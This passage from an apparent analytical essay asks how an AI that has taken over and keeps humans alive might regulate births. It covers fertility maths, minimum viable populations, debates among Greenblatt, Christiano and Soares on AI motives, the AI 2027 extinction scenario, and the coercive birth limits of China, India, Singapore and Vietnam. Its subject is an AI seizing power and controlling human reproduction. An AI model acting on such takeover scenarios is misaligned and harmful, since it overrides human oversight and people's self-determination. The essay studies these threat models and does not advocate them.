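Subsidies, however, leave the rest of modern life as it is. After finding that none of the usual explanations for low birth rates fits the pattern, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conjectured that the cause is modernity. In a society of large organisations and formal qualifications, a third child is expensive and having none is cheap, and women's position at work has changed more than men's role at home. If they are right, a keeper that ended the need for jobs and qualifications would remove the cause, which no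 government has done. They also expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than their poorer neighbours, and the richest countries to end up with the highest fertility, though still below replacement. If so, wealth alone would raise birth rates somewhat, but not enough to make the population grow.

If people have few children because of their priorities, abundance could as easily lower fertility as raise it. People with unlimited leisure would have more ways to spend it, and a keeper could offer entertainment or artificial companions that many preferred to family life. Nobody has observed a whole society with both modern contraception and no need to work, so there is no direct evidence for either outcome.

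### People who do not age

The forecasts above all assume that people die at ordinary ages. A keeper with advanced medicine might prevent both ageing and accidental death. If nobody died and each couple had one child, the population would at most double, as in the earlier example. Any average below two children per couple would also keep the population below some limit.

Suppose each generation is a fraction q of the size of the one before. If the first generation has N members, the total is N + Nq + Nq² and so on. When q is below 1, the total approaches:

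N / (1 − q)

With equal numbers of men and women, q is half the number of children each woman has. At 1.5 children per woman, q is 0.75, and the population approaches four times the size of the first generation.

| Children per woman over her whole life | Limit, as a multiple of the first generation | Limit if the first generation is 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 14 billion |
| 1.5 | 4 | 33 billion |
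| 1.66 | 5.9 | 48 billion |
| 1.9 | 20 | 164 billion |
| 2 | No limit: 8.2 billion more each generation | None |
| More than 2 | No limit: each generation is larger than the last | None |

The last column overstates the totals, since many of the 8.2 billion people now alive have already had their children. Even so, without death the present population would grow close to the 38 billion people that the smallest ration supports at 10 kilowatts each. It would stay just within that limit at 1.5 children per woman, but would exceed it in a little over two centuries at 1.66, even though the population would shrink at that birth rate if people still died of old age.

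Small differences in fertility around two children per woman also matter much more when nobody dies. A rate of 1.9, which would slowly shrink a mortal population, would increase a deathless one to twenty times its starting size over many centuries.

These limits depend on people stopping at a certain number of children. Today menopause ends a woman's childbearing at around 50, but a treatment for ageing might remove that barrier. If women had one child every hundred years and never stopped, the population would grow by nearly 0.5% a year and double about every 150 years. This birth rate would be very low by present standards, since most women would reach 100 with one child or none, but the population would keep doubling. Someone who lives for a thousand years may well want another child after the first has been grown up for centuries, but we have no demographic records that show how often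 people would.

If the keeper prevented ageing but not accidents, fertility below replacement would eventually shrink the population. If accidents killed one person in a thousand each year, people would live about 1,000 years on average, and the population could grow for centuries before deaths outnumbered births.

### How long growth might take to return

Hanson argues that in the very long run most people will live close to subsistence, because population will grow until it uses up any surplus. Economists call such a world Malthusian. In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, the cryptographer Wei Dai listed six ways the world might avoid this outcome. A world government might control population everywhere. Strong defences might let nations, or even families, limit their own numbers and keep outsiders away. Nations might limit their populations because raising too many people would leave them too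 few machines to compete with their rivals. Economic growth might turn out to have no limit. People might adopt ideas that lead them to spend their resources on something other than children. Disease, war, natural disasters, aliens or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it might keep the numbers down.

A keeper would be the world government in Dai's list. It would also make some of the other possibilities irrelevant, because kept humans would not compete for military power and a keeper that guarded them well would prevent wars and epidemics. Strong defences could take the form of borders that the keeper enforced between human communities, so that a community that grew quickly would crowd only itself. Hanson replied to Dai that defences might keep incomes high in the nations that limited their populations, but not for the typical person in the world. Among kept humans, some communities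 would then be comfortable while others went hungry, which a keeper that guaranteed a welfare floor could not allow.

The spread of ideas that compete with childbearing is the possibility closest to what is happening now. Dai saw a contest between these ideas and genes that make people resist them. Both will spread, and to keep births down the ideas must stay ahead or at least regain the lead from time to time. A commenter who expected the genes to win predicted that people would evolve to want babies more directly if contraception separated sex from reproduction, and to be harder to entertain if entertainment was more compelling than children. Another thought society could resist this change, much as a body uses signals to stop healthy cells dividing and an immune system to destroy most of those that don't stop. But that defence consists of controls on reproduction, so humans would be enforcing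 a limit on each other in place of the keeper's.

If people still age, the premise that their numbers will grow without limit is therefore probably false for the first century or so after a takeover. Most populations would be shrinking, and even a community that doubled every 20 years would start too small to matter. The premise becomes much more plausible over several centuries, because a single group could end the decline if it had large families and enough of its children stayed in the group. Over thousands of years, preventing growth would require something to keep suppressing fertility, because selection would constantly favour people who want more children. If ageing ends, the keeper may have to decide whether to limit numbers within the first two or three centuries, even at today's birth rates.

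A keeper could leave births unrestricted until the population began to grow again. But the longer it waited, the more its humans would descend from people who had wanted large families when others did not, and a limit would then apply to the people least willing to accept it.

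## How few people a weak preference for humans requires

Whether a small number of people would satisfy the AI, as premise 3 assumes, depends on what it weakly prefers. It might be unwilling to kill anyone now alive, or it might want to satisfy the wishes of people now alive. It might want humans to exist as a species, as many of us want pandas to exist, or it might want humans to flourish in large numbers. Any of these preferences could save people during a takeover, but they lead to different policies on births.

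### What a birth is worth to the keeper

A comment on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research describes an AI that loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from using a star. This AI gains nothing from a birth. If it objects only to killing people who were alive at the takeover, it could let a child born later starve without losing any utility. If it objects to killing anyone, including people born after the takeover, each birth gives it one more person to keep alive. In both cases, it would prevent births if it could do so without losing utility.

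Limiting births would save the AI very little. At 10 kilowatts per person, a permanent place for one more human takes about 3 × 10^-23 of a star's output, which this AI values at about 3 × 10^-20 units. The commenter supposed that it would also keep people "plausibly happy". If it counted the grief of a couple who could not have a child as even a trillionth of a death, that grief would outweigh the upkeep of about 38 million people. At 1% annual growth, one couple's descendants would take about 1,700 years to reach that number, and the AI could always refuse later births instead. An AI that is merely unwilling to kill would therefore limit births, but a very slight concern for how people feel could delay that limit for a long time.

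Premise 3 fits best if the AI wants humans to exist as a species. It then gains a great deal from having enough people to keep the species going, and nothing from having more. It also has no reason to ask those people what they want. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* treats this outcome as close enough to extinction to give a single probability for either the death of everyone or "a tiny fraction of humans kept alive in zoo-like conditions".

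An AI that wants many thriving humans would welcome births, but if that preference is weak, it might not save anyone. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued a star full of thriving humans at a hundredth of what else it could do with the star would keep no humans at all. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to spend about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources on something however rich one becomes. If the AI cares about human numbers in that way, it would set aside a share of its resources for humans and want as many people as that share could support. It would have no reason to refuse a birth until the population reached that limit. If people had too few children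 to reach it, the AI might press them to have more, or produce the children itself.

The same disagreement affects how generous a keeper would be overall. Greenblatt wrote that giving humans a whole star in the long run would take far less than 10^-20 of all galactic resources, which is negligible compared with what the AI would lose through the delay needed to save them in the first place. By the earlier estimates of reachable stars, a delay that lost the AI a billionth of them would lose about 800 billion stars, so one more would hardly matter. An AI that sets aside a share of its resources for humans could easily spare that star, but an AI that decides separately how it would most like to use each star would keep it, however much it had already given up.

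The AI might also spare people because someone else wants it to. Greenblatt attributed about 60% of the plausibility of an AI sparing people to trade with outside parties, and 40% to the AI's own concern. In a trade, the buyers would set the terms. Another commenter suggested that some buyers would pay for a living humanity with its own star, while others would prefer a pristine copy in storage to a humanity that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Buyers who wanted the stored copy would have no reason to want people to have children.

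### Kindness towards people who already exist

A preference for satisfying living people's wishes is harder to apply to births, because people wish for children. Christiano and Soares argued about such a preference in 2023, in the comments on one of Soares's essays. Christiano called it kindness, by which he meant that an agent uses at least a small part of its resources to help existing weaker agents get what they want.

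An AI might need very little kindness to spare humans. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. He then argued that people would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker creatures, and that humans are our only example of a highly intelligent mind. A mind with many separate preferences is more likely to have a kind one, and neither evolution nor training puts much pressure on it to lose a preference that uses so few resources. He therefore found it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than we are.

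Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would find that way. It might grant every wish literally, so that only the most careful people survived unharmed. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He expected that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. He thought that even a "small, limited, ultimately-childless" good future was too much to hope for, though he was unsure whether to put his confidence above 90%.

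Soares mentioned childlessness in passing without arguing for it, but Christiano's definition of kindness gives a reason to expect it. Kindness in his sense extends to agents who exist. An unconceived child has no wishes to satisfy, so the AI would create one only because someone already alive wanted it to.

Christiano's reply gives a reason to think childlessness is less likely. He argued that anyone really trying to help people asks them, and tries something else if they hate the proposed help. In practice, respecting people's preferences includes respecting their autonomy, which doesn't require working out what they would want after perfect reflection. A keeper this kind would soon learn that many people want children and would resent a ban. Soares answered that he worried less about help people would reject than about a series of changes that they accepted one by one and that left them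 somewhere they would never have chosen. Birth rates could fall this way if people welcomed each new entertainment or artificial companion the keeper offered until hardly anyone had children. Soares did become somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

If the AI grants people's wishes for children, the population may grow again. Each child becomes a person with wishes, and the outcome depends on whether the AI counts those wishes too. Suppose it cares only about people who were alive at the takeover. Their children and grandchildren matter to it only because the original people love them, so once the last of the original people has died, nobody's wishes count and the survivors have no protection. An AI that had ended ageing could delay that last death for a very long time.

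Suppose instead that the AI cares about whoever is alive at the time. The population would then grow if people wanted more children than are needed to replace themselves. If women wanted and had 2.3 children on average, where replacement is 2.1, each generation would be about 10% larger than the last. A population of 8.2 billion would double in about 230 years and in about 500 would reach 38 billion, the most that the smallest ration supports. If women wanted 1.66, growth would not be a problem, at least until people from large families made up most of the population. If growth continued, the AI would eventually have to choose between the wishes of would-be parents and those of everyone who would have to live on a smaller share. It could refuse a birth out of the same concern for living people that had led it to allow earlier ones.

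A keeper could also satisfy people's wishes in ways that few of them would choose. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI that separates humans so that they cannot kill each other and grants each person wishes within a fixed energy budget. Nobody could then start a family in the usual way. People could perhaps wish for a child, but the energy to support it would presumably come out of the parent's budget, which would limit births without any rule against them. Yudkowsky and Soares offered this as an example of how an AI's slight care for people could go wrong, not as a prediction.

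### How small a population can last

If the AI only wants the species to continue, it needs no more people than the minimum viable population. Small populations can die out by chance, for instance from an epidemic or because too few girls are born in one generation. They also suffer from inbreeding. Each of us has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and many harmful variants do damage only if both copies have them. Related parents are more likely to both pass on the same harmful variant.

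Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient, F, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. It is 25% for the child of a brother and sister, 6.25% for the child of first cousins and about 1.6% for the child of second cousins. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, took 5% as the level at which harmful effects begin.

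In a closed population everyone eventually becomes related, however carefully they choose their partners. The speed depends on the *effective population size*, Ne. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and only chance differences in family size, that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. If nobody in the first generation is related, the average F after t generations is:

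F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

In a population with an effective size of 50, inbreeding rises by about 1 percentage point per generation at first. It reaches 5% after five generations and 63% after a hundred, or about 3,000 years. With an effective size of 1,000, inbreeding takes a hundred generations to reach 5%.

Effective size is usually smaller than the number of people alive, since children and old people don't reproduce and some adults have much larger families than others. For a generation of N adults that exactly replaces itself, a standard approximation is:

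Ne = 4N / (V + 2)

V is the variance in the number of children each adult has. If family sizes differ only by chance, V is about 2 and Ne equals N. If half the adults have four children and the other half have none, V is 4 and Ne falls to two thirds of N. If everyone has exactly two children, V is zero and Ne is twice N. A keeper that wanted as few people as possible would have a reason to control who has children as well as how many are born. A simple population cap leaves people freer but loses more genetic variety, because family sizes remain unequal.

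Conservation biologists long used a rule of thumb that the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. Under this rule, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variation to go on adapting. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues recommended doubling both numbers, to 100 in the short term, to keep the loss of fitness over five generations below 10%, and 1,000 in the long term. Much of the evidence behind these rules comes from livestock, fruit flies and other animals, so they give only a rough idea of what humans need.

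The estimates for humans come mostly from research on starships that would take many generations to arrive. Such a ship resembles a sealed habitat that a keeper might provide, since nobody can join or leave. The anthropologist John Moore simulated marriages and births in small migrating groups and concluded that a 200-year voyage should start with 150 to 180 people, according to Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017).

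Marin and Beluffi tried to find the smallest crew for a much longer voyage, of 6,300 years. Their program tracked each person year by year. It removed the dead, paired men and women of the permitted ages at random, and allowed for infertility and the chance of not conceiving. In year 2500 of the voyage, a disaster killed 30% of the crew. The ship had room for 500 people. Women could have an average of three children each while it was less than 90% full, but once it reached that level, nobody could conceive until enough people had died. The program also forbade any mating between relatives.

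No simulated voyage succeeded with fewer than 28 founders. About half succeeded with 50 founders, at least 94% with 68, and all of them with 98. In a sample of ten voyages that began with 60 people, three crews died out within the first thousand years. None died out later, because the surviving crews had filled their ships by then. Each result comes from 100 voyages, so a true failure rate of 2 or 3% with 98 founders could easily have gone undetected.

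The figure of 98 counts only the founders, who soon grew to a population of about 450, so a keeper would need to support many more than 98 people. Marin and Beluffi also called it a lower limit, because they left out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift, the loss of gene variants by chance. Drift would matter a great deal. After a few dozen generations everyone on board would share ancestors, so the ban on inbreeding could only have excluded fairly close relatives. If the 450 people had an effective size of 450, which is probably too high, the formula above gives an average F of about 18% by the end of the voyage. That is between the values for children of half-siblings and children of full siblings, although selection would have removed some of the harmful genes.

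In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended much larger numbers for a voyage of only five generations, or about 150 years. He proposed 14,000 to 44,000 founders, preferably 40,000, of whom 23,400 would count towards the effective size. He considered earlier proposals of a few hundred people far too low. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes him as saying that even 10,000 people could set out with a good amount of genetic diversity and survive "a bad disease sweep".

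Marin and Beluffi objected that Smith had multiplied statistics together instead of simulating many voyages, so he could not say how often a given crew would fail. But their estimate differs from his mainly because they asked how many people it takes to avoid dying out, while Smith wanted the travellers to stay healthy, keep much of humanity's genetic variety and recover from at least one severe catastrophe. A keeper could prevent most catastrophes and treat most inherited diseases, so it could manage with far fewer people than Smith's ships. If its humans had the same ratio of effective size to headcount as his crew, the revised long-term standard of an effective size of 1,000 would require about 1,700 people.

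### Stored genomes and altered humans

A keeper could need even fewer people if it stored eggs, sperm or embryos from those alive at the takeover. Each stored embryo that a woman later carried would bring back genes that the living population had lost. Marin notes that starship designers have considered sending embryos so that the ship could be smaller. A superintelligent AI could presumably build cells from recorded genomes, each about three billion letters long and small enough to fit on a memory stick, and grow children outside the body. It would then need no living humans to preserve the species, and could let them die out and recreate them at any time.

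Genetics would then no longer set a minimum. The number of living people would depend on whether the AI thought records alone were enough for humans to exist. In the discussion of his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt agreed with a commenter that uploads which the AI pauses and never restarts are as good as dead. But he thought that running at least some of them would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would do so. The same might hold for keeping a few hundred people in a habitat. A motive that a stored file could satisfy, such as curiosity about human biology, would not lead the AI to keep even that many alive.

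The commenter who raised the fruit example also wondered why an AI with small motivations about the Earth would act on the one we want rather than some stranger one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an outcome of that sort in its "race" ending, where misaligned American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor that takes over in 2030. The successor kills most people within hours using engineered germs, and its drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. Human genomes go into a memory bank along with those of other animals and plants.

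The scenario does include living, humanlike creatures, but the AI has engineered them. They are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", and they spend their days in something like an office, reading reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving of it. This satisfies some of the AI's drives, presumably because training rewarded its predecessors for work that people approved of. An AI that can design such creatures can make as many as it wants, so it could leave out the desire for children. *AI 2027* is a story meant to make one possible future concrete, and it gives no probability for this detail, but it shows how an AI could have a lasting use for something like humans and still have no reason to keep real ones.

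### Decline without killing

An AI that wanted only a small population of real humans, and was unwilling to kill, could hold births at about 1.05 per woman, the rate that halves each generation. A population of 8.2 billion would then fall to 10,000 after 19.6 halvings:

log₂(8,200,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 19.6

With 30 years between generations, this takes about 590 years. Using the high or low estimate of the minimum makes little difference. The population would fall to Smith's 40,000 after about 530 years and to Marin and Beluffi's 98 after about 790.

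This policy would spare everyone now alive and allow most couples who wanted a child to have one. About 8.2 billion more people would be born during the decline, roughly as many as were alive at the start. Even the starting population would need only about a fifth of the smallest energy ration, so an AI with any reluctance to kill would gain almost nothing by speeding up the decline. South Korea's fertility is already below the rate this decline requires, so the AI might not have to restrict births in some countries.

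Estimates of how many people would die in a takeover do not count the people who would never be born. Greenblatt counted humanity as extinct only if the takeover caused everyone to die within 300 years. After 300 years of halving, about 8 million people would still be alive. If the keeper had ended ageing, humanity could avoid counting as extinct even if no one ever had another child. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes distinguished everyone dying suddenly within a century from vastly fewer people being born and thriving over more than 500 years, and thought the second was much more likely.

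Stopping the decline could be harder than starting it. Marin and Beluffi tested a fixed rule under which women had an average of two children, all between the ages of 35 and 40. A crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only until about year 1300, so each generation was roughly a quarter smaller than the last. The crews shrank because some people were infertile, died young or did not conceive in time, and the rule did not let anyone else make up for them. When the number of children could vary with the population, a crew of 150 still died out if women could not start having children until 35, but it survived if they could start at 33.

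A keeper that wanted a small population to last would therefore have to continually adjust its limit and sometimes encourage births instead of preventing them. By then, its humans might have lived for centuries in a society where one child was normal. If they did not want more, the keeper would have to persuade them, force them, or raise children from stored embryos itself.

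## How states have limited births, and with what results

Several governments have limited births, though none had nearly as much power over people as an AI keeper would. They took up the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, when world population was growing by about 2% a year and many experts doubted that free contraception would slow it enough. "Beyond Family Planning", a 1969 article by Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, a research organisation in New York, reviewed 29 proposals for going further than free contraception. Some were mild, such as pensions for poor parents with few children. Others would have let the government decide who could have a child. The physicist William Shockley wanted every girl to receive a long-lasting contraceptive implant that doctors would remove only with official approval.

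*Memorandum to Bernard Berelson* (Jaffe, 1969) tabulated similar ideas, including compulsory sterilisation for nearly all parents of two children and a rule allowing only a limited number of adults to have children. The biologist Paul Ehrlich considered whether chemists could find a way to sterilise people through their food or water, according to *The Pursuit of the Unwanted, part 5*, a critical history by the advocacy group C-Fam.

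Berelson judged the proposals by six criteria: whether the technology was ready, whether a government would adopt the measure, could administer it, and could afford it, whether it was ethical, and whether it would work. No proposal did well on all six. Compulsory measures would probably have cut births the most, but he rated them poorly on technology, politics, administration and ethics. He concluded that voluntary family planning compared well with the alternatives. Within 15 years India and China had adopted some of the harsher measures anyway.

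### China's birth quotas

China's government limited births on a larger scale than any other, starting a decade before the one-child rule. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes the campaign of the 1970s, whose slogan was "later, longer, fewer". Women in cities had to wait until 25 to marry, and women in the countryside until 23. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and stop at two children in cities or three in villages. Local birth-planning workers kept records of each woman's births, contraceptives and even menstrual cycles. Some factories had a quota for births as well as for production, and a woman without an allotment for that year was not supposed to get pregnant even if she was below her limit. Officials threatened to deny registration to any child over the limit, which would have cut the child off from ration coupons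 and school. China's total fertility rate fell from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade.

The leadership wanted income per person to grow faster still, and began to consider a one-child limit in 1978. Song Jian, a missile scientist with access to computers, supplied a scientific-sounding case for it. His group calculated that China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each, and that the best population for that date was 700 million or less. A keeper might make the same argument about compounding, with the same weak point. Song assumed that the growth rate would not change for a century. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, add that he took the figure of three children from a 1975 survey. When better data showed that the rate that year had been about 3.6, he wrote that the difference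 had no effect on the projection. But a fertility rate a fifth higher would make a population roughly twice as large after four generations as it would otherwise be.

China's Communist Party announced the one-child policy nationally in an open letter to its members on 25 September 1980. Enforcement peaked in 1983, when doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and inserted 17.8 million contraceptive intrauterine devices (IUDs). Yet after an initial drop, fertility rose again and then fluctuated for most of the decade. One reason was that the government had stopped insisting on late marriage, so many couples had their first child sooner. Another was that villagers had become harder to monitor after the government broke up the collective farms.

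The one-child limit was also too hard to enforce in the countryside. From 1984 most rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, which demographers call a 1.5-child rule. Ethnic minorities had looser limits, and two only children who married each other could also have two children. *Navigating identity*, a study of Chinese women adopted as children, lists other exemptions that most provinces introduced in 1982, such as one for couples whose first child was disabled. If everyone had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, close to two thirds of the population would have had one child.

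Births finally fell after a crackdown in 1991. According to Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, China's government made local officials personally responsible for birth targets, and those who missed them could lose their posts even if they did everything else well. Couples already had to apply for permission to have a child. Fines for unauthorised births rose to two or three times an average annual salary in many provinces, and families typically paid them in instalments over 7 or 14 years. Later fines reached four to eight times local salaries. The film director Zhang Yimou paid more than $1.2 million for two births over his quota.

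Many parents hid their extra children or gave them to other families to raise. The 1991 decree encouraged equally harsh penalties for the adopters, and some parents then abandoned babies, usually daughters. Foreign families later adopted 120,000 children from state orphanages.

China recorded 328.9 million abortions between 1971 and 2010, according to Medical Xpress' *China performed 330 mn abortions since 1971* (2013). Vatican Radio (2013) reported official totals of 196 million sterilisations and 403 million IUD insertions. These figures include both operations people chose and operations officials forced on them, so they measure the size of the programme better than the amount of coercion.

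China relaxed its one-child policy in steps. From 2013 it allowed a second child if either parent was an only child, and at the end of 2015 it announced a general two-child limit. In 2021 it raised the limit to three and abolished the fines for extra births.

### How many births the limits prevented

Chinese officials have long said that the country's limits prevented 400 million births. The number is based on a study that the national birth-planning agency sponsored in the late 1990s. The study drew a straight line through China's birth rates between 1950 and 1970, extended it to 1998, and found 338 million fewer actual births than the line projected. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the effects of the campaign before it. Wang and colleagues note that the agency began to publicise the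 400 million figure in 2006, when evidence of very low fertility was weakening the case for keeping the agency.

Whyte and colleagues objected that China's birth rate would have fallen without any limits. They chose 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, that had birth rates close to China's in 1970 and no compulsory programme. By 1998 those countries averaged about 22 births a year per thousand people, while the official study's assumed rate for China without limits was more than 28. China's economy also grew much faster than most of theirs, which should have lowered its births further. At least 70% of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 happened before the one-child policy began. Whyte and colleagues called the claim that this policy had prevented 400 million births "entirely bogus", but gave no number of their own.

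Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published independently, projected China's population forward from 1970 as if its fertility had fallen at the average pace of the critics' 16 countries. In this projection, China had 520 million more people by 2015 than it actually did. With Vietnam's fertility instead, the difference was 360 million. He attributed 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child period. Some demographers asked the journal to withdraw his article, as Hvistendahl (2017) reported in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*.

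Goodkind's totals are larger than many people expect because they include the children that people who were never born would have had. For the same reason, he projects that the gap between the population with and without the limits will grow from 520 million in 2015 to 945 million in 2060, long after the limits ended. Because the effect of a birth limit compounds over generations, it would greatly reduce the resources that a patient AI needs to keep humans.

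He also argued that economic growth could not explain why Chinese fertility fell so low. It fell from 2.2 to 1.5 children per woman, mostly by the mid-1990s, soon after the crackdown and before most of the country's growth. Income per person was only about $2,900 when fertility reached 1.5, less than a third of Thailand's at the same point. Wang and colleagues replied that countries had reached 1.5 at incomes anywhere from $3,000 to $38,000, so there was no income threshold. Chinese women were already well educated for such a poor country, and few of their children died, both of which usually lower fertility. Without coercion, Thailand's birth rate had followed much the same path as China's.

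Their strongest point about the 400 million figure is that they could reproduce Goodkind's projection only by letting fertility jump from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, a rise of almost two thirds in one year. With a smaller rebound, to just above three children, the one-child period accounted for between 130 and 239 million people.

| What the projection assumes | Extra people in China by 2015 |
|---|---|
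| No programme from 1970, fertility falls as in Vietnam | 360 million |
| No programme from 1970, fertility falls as in the 16 countries | 520 million |
| No programme from 1970, fertility falls as in India | 940 million |
| 1970s campaign, then no one-child policy, fertility jumps to 4.6 | 400 million |
| 1970s campaign, then no one-child policy, fertility rises to just above 3 | 130 to 239 million |

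Wang and colleagues did not endorse the lower range either. They thought the sensible comparison was with a China that had kept its 1970s limits, since its leaders were never going to drop birth control altogether. Gietel-Basten and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to make that comparison. They built a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries chosen to match China's record before the limits, and found that the earlier campaign greatly lowered fertility and the one-child policy added much less.

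The jump to 4.6 is hard to believe, so Goodkind's figure for the one-child policy is probably much too high. His range for the whole programme since 1970 is more reliable because it assumes a gradual fall in fertility from 5.8, though it still depends on how well slower-growing countries stand in for China. The 1970s matter most for predicting what a keeper could do, and the two sides largely agree about that decade. Whyte and colleagues also thought that coercion played the dominant part in it. China was then a poor farming country, and its government was able to halve fertility from about six children per woman using paper records and neighbourhood informants.

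### After China lifted its limits

Births in China rose from about 16.6 million in 2015 to 17.9 million in 2016, the first year of the two-child policy, and then fell almost every year. China's statistics bureau counted 9.54 million births in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025, the last figure less than half the 2016 total. This pattern suggests that the limits had not been holding back a strong wish for children.

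The Chinese government now pays parents for births it once fined them for. People's Daily Online (2026), in *China to create more friendly environment for childbearing*, reports a yearly subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about $530) for each child under three, which began in 2025, and free schooling in the last year of kindergarten. By August 2026, more than 25 million small children had received that year's payment. In January 2026, the government also began charging value-added tax on contraceptives. Its current five-year plan aims only to "stabilize the number of newborns", although it had expected a baby boom if it relaxed its rules.

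Lifting the limits gave couples back the legal freedom to have a second or third child and freed them from the fines and inspections. But the limits had already left fewer women of childbearing age, and the wish for larger families did not return. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, a 2025 paper on whether the policy had trapped China in low fertility, notes that neither looser rules nor baby bonuses have raised births much.

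Goodkind thinks two decades of heavy fines led parents to want only one child, and that prosperity later made small families easier to accept. His critics attribute most of the change to prosperity. South Korea and Taiwan reached even lower fertility without compulsory limits, which favours the critics, but both explanations could be partly right. If Goodkind is partly right, a keeper might need to enforce a limit strictly for only a generation or two before most people stopped resisting it. It is unclear how long the effect would last, because selection would keep favouring people who still wanted large families.

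### India's sterilisation targets

India's government set targets for how many people officials had to sterilise, rather than limiting family size as China did. It had for years paid people to be sterilised, but the pressure rose sharply after June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, made sterilisation one of his causes.

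The central government gave each state a target, and the states passed it down to districts and then to teachers, policemen and clerks, some of whom could lose pay or promotion if they did not bring in enough people to be sterilised. A policy of April 1976 paid 150 rupees to someone who accepted sterilisation after two children, 100 after three and 70 after four or more. In some places, officials withheld such things as ration cards, licences or loans until people produced a sterilisation certificate. Police surrounded some villages and took men away for vasectomies. The state of Maharashtra passed a law to make sterilisation compulsory after three children, but it never came into force.

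Doctors in India sterilised about 2.7 million people in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million in the next, nearly twice that year's target of 4.3 million. Most were men. A government inquiry, the Shah Commission, later counted more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations and hundreds of complaints from unmarried people. Some of the men were too old to have more children, so their operations counted towards the target without preventing any births. Targets for the number of operations often have this problem, and a keeper that could count pregnancies directly would have no reason to set such a target.

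Gandhi called an election for March 1977. She lost her seat, and her Congress party fell from the 352 seats it had won in 1971 to 154. Voters had many grievances, but the party did especially badly in the northern states, where the sterilisation drive had been harshest. In the following year the number of operations dropped below one million, and the new government renamed the programme "family welfare". The backlash made Indian politicians wary of forcing birth control on men for decades, and sterilisation shifted mostly to women.

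### Penalties in Singapore and a milder quota in Vietnam

Singapore discouraged large families without banning them. Under its "Stop at Two" campaign, which began in 1972, the government raised hospital fees with each delivery, ended paid maternity leave after the second child, cut tax relief for later children and took away large families' priority for public housing. It also gave children a better chance of a place at a popular primary school if their parents had accepted sterilisation after one or two births.

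Singapore's fertility fell from about 3.1 children per woman in 1970 to replacement level in 1975 and 1.4 in 1986. The campaign to limit births accounts for only part of the decline, because fertility had already dropped from about 4.7 in 1965, before the penalties, and also fell steeply in Hong Kong. In 1984 the government began to encourage university graduates to have children, while offering less educated women S$10,000 to be sterilised. The ruling party's vote share fell by about 13 percentage points at that year's election, partly because of this policy, and the government soon dropped the school privileges it had given graduates' children. By 1987 it was worried about a shortage of workers and had a new slogan, "Have three, or more if you can afford it". Fertility recovered to nearly two in 1988, an auspicious year in the Chinese zodiac, but had fallen to 0.87 by 2025.

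Vietnam is the only country that followed China in setting a national birth quota. In the late 1980s it called for a limit of two children, with fines in some areas. Goodkind puts the typical fine at two to seven months' income, compared with two to seven years' in China. Later, the rule mainly affected Communist Party members, who could be reprimanded or lose a promotion. Fertility fell to about two children per woman and stayed there for two decades, so the limit ended up close to the number most couples were having anyway.

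By 2024 Vietnam's fertility rate had fallen to 1.91 children per woman, and to about 1.4 in Ho Chi Minh City. The government feared that the population would age before the country grew rich, so in June 2025 it ended the limit and let couples decide how many children to have and when. It is too early to say whether births will rise, but nothing in Singapore's or China's experience suggests that they will.

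### Licences that parents could trade

All these programmes treated people who badly wanted a third child much like people who hardly wanted one. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed an alternative, which no country has tried, in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Each young woman would receive certificates entitling her to 2.2 children, divided into units of a tenth of a child. She could use them, sell them or give them away, and anyone who collected ten units could have a child. The government would fix the total number of births, and families would decide among themselves who had them.

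Suppose four couples each receive two licences, eight in all. The table gives the most that each couple would pay for each successive child.

| Couple | Most it would pay for each child, in order | Children with no limit | Children with licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $30,000 | 4 | 3 |
| B | $90,000, $50,000, $20,000 | 3 | 2 |
| C | $70,000, $40,000, $10,000 | 3 | 2 |
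| D | $35,000 | 1 | 1 |

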